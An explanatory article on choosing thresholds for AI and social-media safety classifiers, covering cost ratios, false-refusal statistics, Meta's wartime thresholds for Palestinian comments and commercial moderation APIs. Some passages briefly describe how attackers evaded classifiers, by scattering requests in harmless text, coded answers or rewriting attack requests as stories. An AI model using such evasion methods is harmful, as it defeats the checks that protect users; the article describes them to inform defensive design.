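# How thresholds for AI safety classifiers are chosen, and who bears their errors

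## What a safety classifier's threshold does

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model that answers a user, that scores text for a defined kind of harm, such as instructions for making a weapon or signs that the writer may be suicidal. Social media companies used such classifiers on posts for years before AI companies applied them to chatbot conversations. A threshold, or operating point, turns the score into a decision. If the score is above the threshold, the system acts, perhaps by refusing the request; otherwise, the exchange continues as normal.

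No classifier separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, so lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, knowingly or not, how many harmless requests to refuse for each harmful one stopped. The people affected by the errors, such as a microbiology student whose question is refused or the victim of a scam that a filter missed, rarely take part in that decision.

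The threshold is separate from the classifier's scope, which is the written definition of what it should catch. If the scope covers all laboratory work with viruses, a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's question is correctly applying that definition, so the scope needs to change rather than the threshold.

### Where the classifier sits and what its score means

An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it. An exchange classifier checks the request and answer together, because harm may show only in the combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier pair of input and output classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in coded language. When a single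 exchange classifier replaced the pair, human testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the checking took about 50% more computation.

Some classifiers, called guard models, are language models trained only for this job, and their developers often release them for others to run. A probe is a far smaller classifier, a simple function that reads the main model's internal activations. These are numbers the main model already computes as it processes text, so a probe adds almost no computation.

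A guard model typically answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". To produce a score, software rescales the raw values the model assigned to the two words so that they add up to one, as Liu, Huang and colleagues explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The score can be read as a probability of harm only if it is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of all exchanges that score 0.9 are harmful, and likewise at every other value. A classifier can rank exchanges by risk nearly correctly and still give badly calibrated scores.

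### What follows a flag

When a request scores above the threshold, the classifier flags it, and companies handle flagged requests in different ways. The simplest is to block the request, so the user gets a refusal. Another is fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In its account of the model's biology safeguards, Anthropic explains that flagged requests go to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic blocks some requests without fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, according to one of its support pages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes similarly rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

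A flag can also send a conversation to a human reviewer, or lead to a warning, a suspended account or a report to an outside authority. The harm from a false positive depends on the action. Most users lose little from a slightly weaker answer, but someone whose account is closed may lose months of work. A company can reasonably use the same score for both actions, with a low threshold for fallback and a much higher one for closing accounts.

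A request can go unanswered because the classifier blocks it or because the main model, which has usually been trained to decline some requests, refuses it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, counted the two separately. They put Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies, in front of a small open language model. On 720 prompts labelled harmful, the number answered fell from 527 to 17. By the study's automatic count, the language model alone refused 3 of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. With Jev blocking everything that scored 0.5 or more, 27 went unanswered, and Jev accounted for 24 of them, including "What is suicide?". Raising Jev's threshold would let some of the 24 through but would not affect the other 3. A user who sees only a short apology cannot tell which system declined the request.

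### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful content that the classifier flags. Harmful content that it doesn't flag is missed harm, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags. When such a flag leads to a block or a weaker model's answer, the result is a false refusal. Precision is the share of flagged content that is harmful. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, regardless of the threshold.

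Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its engineers are choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Threshold A (lower) | Threshold B (higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 20 |
| False refusals | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 1.9% | about 14% |

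Precision under A is very low, with about 98 of every 100 flags falling on harmless exchanges. This is more because harm is rare than because the classifier is weak. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

To choose between A and B, the engineers need the differences between the columns. Going from B to A catches 15 more harmful exchanges and refuses about 4,500 more harmless ones, or about 300 for each additional catch. A is the better threshold only if preventing one missed harm is worth more than about 300 false refusals. The number of false refusals that a decision-maker will accept to prevent one missed harm is the cost ratio, and every choice of threshold implies one, even if nobody wrote it down. The average under A is only about 53 false refusals per harmful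 exchange caught, because it includes the easier catches that B also makes, so relying on it would understate the false refusals added by each extra catch.

Engineers often plot a classifier's possible thresholds as points on a precision-recall curve, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. Lowering the threshold moves the point right, towards higher recall, and usually down, towards lower precision. A better classifier has a higher curve, with greater precision at the same recall.

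The older ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that this curve can mislead when harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. On an axis that runs from 0 to 100%, false positive rates of 0.5% and 0.05% are almost indistinguishable, although in the example they produce 5,000 and 500 false refusals.

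The precision-recall curve shifts with the base rate. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier at threshold A would have a precision of about 16%, and each additional harmful exchange caught would bring about 30 false refusals instead of 300. One threshold can therefore affect two groups of users quite differently if their base rates differ.

### The cost-ratio rule

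For a calibrated score, decision theory gives the best threshold directly. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed harm. Blocking does damage only if the exchange was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the exchange through does damage only if it was harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper action when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

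p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form, in which correct decisions may also have costs or benefits. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the shorter version above.

With a cost ratio of 300, the rule sets the threshold at 1/301, or about 0.33%. In the worked example, A flags about 4,515 exchanges that B lets through, and 15 of them are harmful, which is also 0.33%. A company that holds to this cost ratio should therefore refuse people who are almost certainly innocent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

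The rule gives a threshold of 0.5 only when the two errors are equally harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its decisions that are correct, makes the same assumption. It also found that accuracy was the most common measure in the relevant papers at two of three machine-learning conferences in 2024. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, describes 0.5 as the common default for guard models. Two of the guard models it examined had their highest F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally, at a threshold of around 0.1.

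### Why companies seldom apply the rule

Nobody has agreed on the cost of refusing a homework question, let alone the cost of helping someone build a weapon, and the rule needs the ratio of the two. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless biology requests on Fable 5, which it calls a safety margin, and defends this by saying that the cost of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". That supports a high cost ratio but doesn't give a number. Very high ratios also make the method unworkable in practice. If one missed harm outweighs a million false refusals, the rule puts the threshold at a probability of one in a million, and no existing score is reliable at that resolution. Ling and Sheng's short version also assumes that every missed harm costs the same, which is untrue of a category that ranges from crude insults to credible threats.

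Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks, measuring the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right. The models were overconfident, with many predictions made at between 90% and 100% certainty. Even the best model had a gap of 14.4 percentage points on users' requests, and the best on answers had a gap of 11.4. Attacks widened the gap. WildGuard classified adversarial requests well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration gap on them reached 34.9 points.

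Engineers can correct scores after training, most simply by dividing the raw values by a constant (temperature scaling), but this doesn't change how the exchanges rank. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for prompt injection, which is text written to slip unauthorized instructions into an AI application. One classifier, Prompt Guard 2, missed some attacks because it put their probability of being attacks at about 1% on average. Scaling made those scores less extreme, but the classifier still missed all of these attacks at the 0.5 threshold.

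A change in the base rate also spoils calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, and the classifier gives an exchange a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 101, or a probability of roughly 1%. Elkan gives the formula for this conversion, which assumes that both harmful and harmless exchanges in live traffic resemble their counterparts in the test set.

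Attackers try to make that assumption false by looking for wording that scores low, so a threshold chosen on last month's attacks may perform much worse on next month's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drop at Google DeepMind for a probe that detects requests to carry out cyberattacks. At a single threshold, the paper's selected probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests, but 42% when another model had rewritten the requests as stories.

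### The rules in use instead

Most developers choose a threshold by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. Commonly, they fix the false refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set Anthropic's exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Engineers can measure the false refusal rate on ordinary traffic, without any harmful examples, and attackers have little influence over it, but fixing it places no limit on misses. The rate can also change when the traffic does. Anthropic's classifier refused 0.038% of production queries, while a threshold that Cognetti and Krishnamachari set to refuse 10% of one part of their harmless prompts refused 14% of the rest.

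With a recall floor, the developer instead decides what share of harmful content the system must catch and accepts however many false refusals result. Lan and colleagues tested a system in which a fast classifier passes uncertain inputs to a large language model for review. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and it still blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless ones. The test set was deliberately difficult and 88% of it was attacks, so a live service would see different figures, but a strict recall floor pushes false refusals up wherever harmful and harmless inputs look alike.

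A precision floor makes more sense where a person reads every flag, because precision determines the workload. Under threshold A, a reviewer would read about 54 exchanges to find one harmful one, and under B about 7. But precision falls whenever harm becomes rarer, even if the classifier has not changed, and a developer with a fixed floor must then raise the threshold. Other developers combine precision and recall into a single score and choose the threshold that maximises it. *AlignTree* (2025), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), uses the F-beta score, in which the parameter beta sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

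The Youden index is recall minus the false positive rate, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses its maximum as the "optimal" threshold. This is a very aggressive choice for rare harms, even though it looks neutral because it gives the two rates equal weight. In the worked example, one percentage point of the harmful exchanges is a single exchange, and one percentage point of the harmless ones is about 10,000. Weighting the rates equally therefore treats one missed harmful exchange as being as bad as about 10,000 wrongly flagged harmless ones, a ratio far above the 300 at which A overtakes B.

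Kezins and colleagues compare it with a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score that any known harmful example receives, so that the classifier misses none of them. A single odd or mislabelled example can lower this threshold a lot. The threshold also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch harmful content nobody has collected yet. The researchers drew boundaries around the internal representations of known toxic texts. In all three classifiers they tested, they found points inside those boundaries that would pass as harmless even at the pessimistic threshold.

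| Rule | Example setting | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of false refusals | at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges | B |
| Recall floor | at least 90% | A |
| Precision floor | at least 10% | B |
| Youden index | highest recall minus false positive rate | A |
| No known harmful example missed | lowest score among known examples | neither, if those examples include the five that A misses |

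Published error weights are rare, but Kramár and colleagues give theirs. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives among harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, at a base rate of one attack in 10,000 requests, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false refusals in ordinary traffic. The weight on missed attacks was originally 1, which made one missed attack equal to about 200 false refusals at the same base rate. An appendix explains that they raised it after seeing "extremely high false negative rates". Leaving aside the cybersecurity questions, this revision would change the choice in the worked example from threshold B to threshold A.

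### Two classifiers in a row

Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so companies often use a two-stage cascade, in which a cheaper classifier screens everything and passes what looks suspicious to the larger one, which decides. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a flag leads only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In a later version that used a probe as the first stage, the share was about 5.5%, and the whole system refused 0.05% of production queries.

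The recalls of the two stages multiply. If the first stage sends 95% of harmful exchanges to the second, and the second flags 85% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. This holds only if engineers measured the 85% on the harmful exchanges that the first stage sends on. If they measured it on all harmful exchanges, the combined recall could be anywhere from 80%, if the two stages miss entirely different exchanges, to 85%, if the second would also miss every exchange the first misses. False positive rates multiply too. If the first stage sends on 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.05%.

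Some cascades use two thresholds on the first score. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe clears everything below the lower threshold and flags everything above the upper one, and a language model classifies the cases in between, about 8% of the total. The benefit of an additional stage depends on how well a single stage could have been tuned. Cognetti and Krishnamachari first tested a two-stage gate that reviewed the answers to mid-scoring prompts. It refused 4% of harmless prompts and let through answers to 5.6% of harmful ones. Raising a single threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 produced the same 4% refusal rate but let through answers to only 4.6% of harmful prompts. Retuning the two-stage gate as well reduced its rate to 3.9%, but on prompts held back from the tuning, with a looser limit on refusals, it did no better than the single threshold.

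### Requests, sessions and users

The rates so far are all per exchange. Companies also publish rates per session and per user, and these can differ widely even for the same system and traffic. For example, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Errors accumulate with use. If errors were random and the false positive rate were 0.05% per request, someone who sent 100 harmless requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false refusal, and someone who sent 1,000 would have a 39% chance. In reality, errors cluster. A virologist may get a false refusal every day while a novelist goes a year without one, so a low average can hide a small group for whom the product barely works. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on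 average. That figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, and converting it into a rate per request would require knowing how long the sessions are.

The meaning of recall also depends on the unit. An attacker can try again, and one success may be enough. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, unless the company closes the account after the first few flags. Other harms build up slowly. OpenAI observes in a 2026 post on context in sensitive conversations that signals of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A classifier that scores each message alone may then pass all of them, and if the people checking it also label messages one at a time, they will record no missed harm.

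## Meta's confidence thresholds for Arabic and Hebrew posts

The best-documented case of a company setting different thresholds for different populations comes from social media, not chatbots. Meta normally hid an Instagram comment as hostile only when its classifier rated it hostile with at least 80% confidence. In October 2023, shortly after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had cut that threshold to 25% for the Palestinian territories. A year earlier, a review commissioned by Meta had found that the company wrongly removed too many Arabic posts and missed too much hostile speech in Hebrew.

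### The 2022 review

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, later recommended an outside review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its review of that period in September 2022.

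BSR found over-enforcement (posts wrongly removed, accounts wrongly penalised) and under-enforcement (violating posts left up) in both languages. Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, while Hebrew had more under-enforcement, largely because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Having no classifier has the same effect as setting a threshold too high for any post to reach, since automation makes no false positives but hostile posts stay up until a person finds them.

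BSR also judged that the Arabic classifiers were likely to be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, partly because the dialect is less common and partly because of how Meta produced the training data. Human reviewers labeled that data, and Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. If a reviewer mistakes a local idiom for a threat, the classifier learns to give similar posts high scores. The same reviewer would also be likely to confirm the classifier's mistakes when checking its work, so Meta's accuracy figures could leave out those errors.

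Each wrong removal added a strike to the user's account, and accumulated strikes made the user's posts harder to find. Meta cancelled a strike when an appeal succeeded, but users who never appealed kept theirs. BSR considered this harm especially serious for journalists and activists during a conflict.

Part of the imbalance came from the scope of Meta's rules rather than from classifier errors. Meta's policy on dangerous organizations banned praise of groups on a list that drew on US terrorism designations, and it made no exception for a group acting as a government. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by praising their own authorities' public services, while Israelis faced no similar restriction. In one well-known error that involved no classifier, an outsourced worker copied terms from a US Treasury list into a blocklist, which hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of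 one of Islam's holiest mosques, from search results.

BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. Its evidence shows the direction of the errors more clearly than their size. Meta had no data on under-enforcement or on how much violating content each language contained, so BSR could not tell how much of the higher detection rate in Arabic was due to a higher rate of violations. BSR published no error rates because Meta's internal data was not good enough for formal disclosure.

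### What Meta changed

Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, promised to assess six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media. It added that publishing the reply did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. None of the recommendations mentions thresholds. In the most relevant ones, BSR asked for working Hebrew classifiers, an assessment of whether to build a classifier for specific Arabic dialects, and better routing of Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect.

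Meta announced a Hebrew classifier in that first reply, and Meta (2023) listed the work as complete. A month later, the Journal reported that Meta had acknowledged internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments, for lack of data. Meta had used "complete" to mean that the classifier existed, even though it wasn't protecting people from hostile Hebrew comments on Instagram.

Meta decided to add software that recognises the dialect of Arabic posts, which helps route them to suitable moderators but doesn't itself make the hostile-speech score more accurate. Meta (2024) reports that the company routed Arabic posts more appropriately after the October 2023 attack and added Hebrew moderators. The full system for sending posts to moderators who probably understand the dialect started in November 2024, more than a year into the war, according to Meta (2025).

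That final update lists 16 recommendations as fully implemented. Meta dropped the proposal to track how much hateful content targets each group, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. Without that tracking, the company can't tell which groups are harmed by the hateful content its classifiers miss. In October 2024, civil society organisations had already called the follow-up insufficient in a joint letter, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

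### The cut from 80% to 25%

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises the Journal's account. After the attack, violent content surged and comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold. Meta first lowered the threshold for the region from 80% to 40%. It was satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violating comments continued to come from the Palestinian territories, so it lowered the threshold there to 25%.

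Meta has since confirmed that it moderated Palestinian comments more strictly, but the percentages still come only from the Journal's reporting. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024 and based partly on leaked documents, includes the confirmation. Meta told the BBC that the measure was a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" and that it had reversed its wartime changes, but did not say when.

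To illustrate the two cuts, suppose people post 100,000 comments, 2,000 of them hostile, and the classifier's scores are calibrated. Of these comments, 1,000 score 80% or more, 1,000 score between 40% and 80%, and 1,000 score between 25% and 40%.

| | 80% threshold | 40% threshold | 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments hidden | 900 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Hostile comments left visible | 1,100 | 500 | 200 |
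| Harmless comments hidden | 100 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Recall | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 75% | 60% |

The first cut hides 600 more hostile comments and 400 more harmless ones. The second hides 300 more hostile comments and 700 more harmless ones, so it hides more harmless comments for each additional hostile one it catches. Together, the two cuts reduce missed hostile comments by about four-fifths and increase wrongly hidden comments twelvefold.

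Under the cost-ratio rule, an 80% threshold implies that hiding a harmless comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one visible. At 40%, leaving the hostile comment visible is one and a half times as bad as hiding the harmless one, and at 25% it is three times as bad. If the scores were equally well calibrated everywhere, Meta was giving half as much weight to wrongly hiding a comment from the Palestinian territories as to wrongly hiding one from Israel or Lebanon.

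### The case for a separate threshold, and the case against

According to Ynetnews, Meta said it needed a lower threshold for Palestinian comments to match its results elsewhere, because more of them broke the rules. A uniform threshold leaves more hostile comments visible where they are more common. Meta therefore chose to even out the hostile speech that remained visible, and accepted that more harmless Palestinian comments would disappear.

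A better argument for the change is that a wartime jump in the base rate may have made the scores miscalibrated. If hostile comments became ten times as common relative to harmless ones, an old score of 25% would correspond to a probability of about 77%. If they became five times as common, a score of 40% would correspond to the same probability. The two thresholds could then amount to the same standard, close to the old 80%. But this depends on the hostile share of comments having risen that much, which an increase in the total number of comments doesn't establish.

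BSR's findings on dialect weaken the argument. If the classifier already scored harmless Palestinian Arabic too highly, a comment scored at 25% had less than a 25% chance of being hostile, and the lower threshold would have hidden many more harmless comments than the table implies. In internal messages that the BBC saw, one Meta engineer warned at the time that the order might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Speakers of Palestinian Arabic could settle the dispute by labelling a random sample of the comments that scored between 25% and 40%. Meta's later updates on the BSR review do not include results from such a test.

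Some of the hidden comments were plainly harmless. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes several, including one made up only of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Instagram moved such comments to the bottom of the thread, where readers had to click to see them. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company hid the flag emoji in some "offensive" contexts and denied that it had a special rule for the flag. It is unknown whether the lower threshold caused these errors.

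The lower threshold most helped people targeted by hostile comments from the Palestinian territories, at a time when some users were taunting Israelis over people killed or kidnapped. It also hid harmless comments by Palestinians. Palestinians also suffered much of the harm from Hebrew comments that Meta missed, because lowering a threshold doesn't affect comments that no classifier scores. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still online. A company could defend either a low threshold or a cautious one in a war, but it is much harder to justify running an aggressive classifier on one side's language while leaving the other side's switched off.

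Outsiders have tried to measure the wider effect. The BBC found that engagement with 20 Palestinian news organisations' Facebook pages fell by 77% in the year after the attack, while it rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. A general loss of interest in Arabic news is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a comment threshold on Instagram from the effects of everything else Meta did. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) reports on an analysis of 3,520 cases that users chose to submit to 7amleh. Because the cases were self-selected, they can document mistakes but can't show how common they were.

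### Lower thresholds for removal

Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts, which affects the user more than hiding a comment does. It told the Oversight Board that the change covered classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language. The stated policy was therefore the same for both populations.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 examined one result, the automatic removal of an Instagram video that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the Gaza hospital. Meta's system also rejected the user's appeal automatically. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board selected the case.

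The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the video's removal. But the system had rejected the appeal because the classifier showed "a high confidence level", so it might well have removed the video under the old threshold too. The video's caption condemned the attack, and Meta's stated policy allowed graphic images that raise awareness of such events, but its automated systems did not appear to be set up to apply a warning screen on that basis.

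The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary limits on speech, but not the removal of graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. To reduce the harm from mistakes, Meta had withheld account strikes when it automatically removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break its rules. The Board welcomed this but considered it insufficient, because the footage still disappeared at a time when few journalists could enter Gaza. As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds.

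### Raising the thresholds in 2025

In January 2025, Meta moved in the opposite direction, announcing that automated detection would focus on illegal content and severe violations and that it would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company also raised its classifiers' thresholds, sometimes required more than one layer of review before removal, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. Meta made these changes because it had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and perhaps one or two in every ten removals were mistaken.

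By Meta's count, mistakes in the United States halved by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta's first global precision figures, published in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, they averaged about 91% and 92%, respectively, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

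Those precision figures are only modestly better than the 80% to 90% implied by Meta's estimate for December 2024. A company can sharply reduce its mistakes without much change in precision by removing fewer posts. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Even if 20% of the earlier removals had been mistakes, they would account for only about 1.5 million of the 4 million difference. Unless users were posting less hate, most of the rest would be posts that Meta would previously have been right to remove. Meta also rewrote its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, so part of the fall comes from a change in what the policy covers rather than from the thresholds.

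To measure missed harm, Meta publishes prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Prevalence has stayed roughly level in most categories but has about tripled for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
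| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affect how they label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

Meta thus acknowledges that reducing mistakes led to somewhat more violent content in early 2025. It is unclear how much of the later increase has the same cause, because the company changed its reviewers' training and procedures in the meantime. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that AI tools would help measure prevalence in subsequent reports, which makes comparison over time even harder. The same document mentions a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

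The 2025 change benefited the people, probably a great many, whose acceptable posts stayed up. It harmed the targets of abuse, who more often had to see a comment and report it before Meta acted. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. The fourfold rise in its headline is compatible with almost flat prevalence of such content across the platform, although a general rise in political hostility may explain some of the increase. Meta kept stricter settings for teenagers and continued to hide bullying from them without waiting for a report.

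The Oversight Board responded in April 2025 with *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, which criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for publishing nothing about any prior study of their effects on human rights. The Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war or in crisis. On the same day, it ordered Meta to take down three posts advocating violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024, and found that the company had been too slow to introduce crisis measures.

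Meta's headline precision figures are global averages, so they can't be used to answer the Board's question. Apart from the error rates that EU law requires platforms to report, the company's regular reports give no precision for Arabic or Hebrew. A Palestinian user in 2026 therefore still can't find out whether the mistakes BSR described in 2022 have become less common.

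## Moderation services that leave the threshold to the customer

Meta built its own classifiers and chose their thresholds, but most companies that run a comment section or a chatbot rent a classifier from a provider. Their software sends each text to the provider, which returns a score or rating. The provider controls what the scores mean and when they change, while the customer chooses the threshold and what happens to text that crosses it. A person whose text is removed has no control over any of this and may not know that a second company was involved.

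### Four services and their defaults

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity", meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The New York Times and other publishers adopted it, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). Perspective returns only a score between 0 and 1, so each customer must choose a cut-off. Jigsaw explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 as opposed to 0.9 and discouraged fully automatic removal (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Moderation*). Even so, many researchers applied a cut-off such as 0.7 without checking that it suited their material. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with moving to another service.

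OpenAI's free moderation endpoint scores text in thirteen categories and adds a yes-or-no flag for each category and for the text overall. In its guide, OpenAI suggests starting with the overall flag but treating the results as signals rather than as an automatic decision to block. Customers can ignore the flags and set their own cut-offs on the scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, where 1 would be perfect. The values range from 0.95 for sexual content to 0.64 for threatening harassment. They show customers which categories are weak, but each value summarises all possible thresholds, so customers can't use it to work out how many errors a particular threshold would produce.

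Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, now sold as *Foundry Safety*, rates content by severity, which Microsoft defines by the consequences of showing it. Raising the threshold therefore means that content must be more severe before the filter acts, not that the classifier must be more certain it is harmful. For the language models it hosts, Microsoft sets the default to Medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, in both prompts and answers. All customers can choose between Low, Medium and High. Switching a filter off requires approval, and Microsoft accepts applications for full control only from "managed customers", a status its documentation describes as closed to newcomers.

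The labels are also easy to misread. Microsoft calls the Low setting "least restrictive", although Low flags everything from mild content upwards and High flags only the worst. A developer who relied on that label and chose Low to reduce false refusals would get more of them.

Google lets developers set the filters on its Gemini models for each request. In mid-2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm unless the developer chose otherwise. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later because the models are safe enough for most uses. Protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply. With the filters off, any errors come from the model's own refusals, which have no threshold for a developer to adjust. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* adds that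 the off setting also returns no ratings, so developers who leave the filters off can't see what they would have caught.

| Service | What it returns | Default in 2026 | Who can change it | Still offered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | score from 0 to 1 | none | customer chooses a cut-off | until 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | scores and flags | OpenAI's flags | customer can apply other cut-offs to the scores | yes, free |
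| Azure AI Content Safety, on hosted language models | severity level | flags Medium and above | any customer, but switching off needs approval | yes |
| Gemini API filters | block or allow, based on rated probability of harm | off for Gemini 2.5 and later | developer, except for core protections | yes |

Google's developer page describes blocking by probability alone, while the Google Cloud version also uses severity by default. The same setting can therefore block different content depending on which Google service a company uses to reach the model.

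### When nobody changes the default

Intermediaries often pass on a default threshold, so few end users get one that someone chose for them. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default Perspective cut-off. The software warned commenters whose text scored higher, and held the comment for a moderator if the revised version still scored above the cut-off. API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, a guide for a product that sits between applications and AI models, has customers leave the threshold fields empty so that OpenAI's flag determines the result, and sets the action to "block". Flagged content is then refused automatically, although OpenAI describes the flag as a signal.

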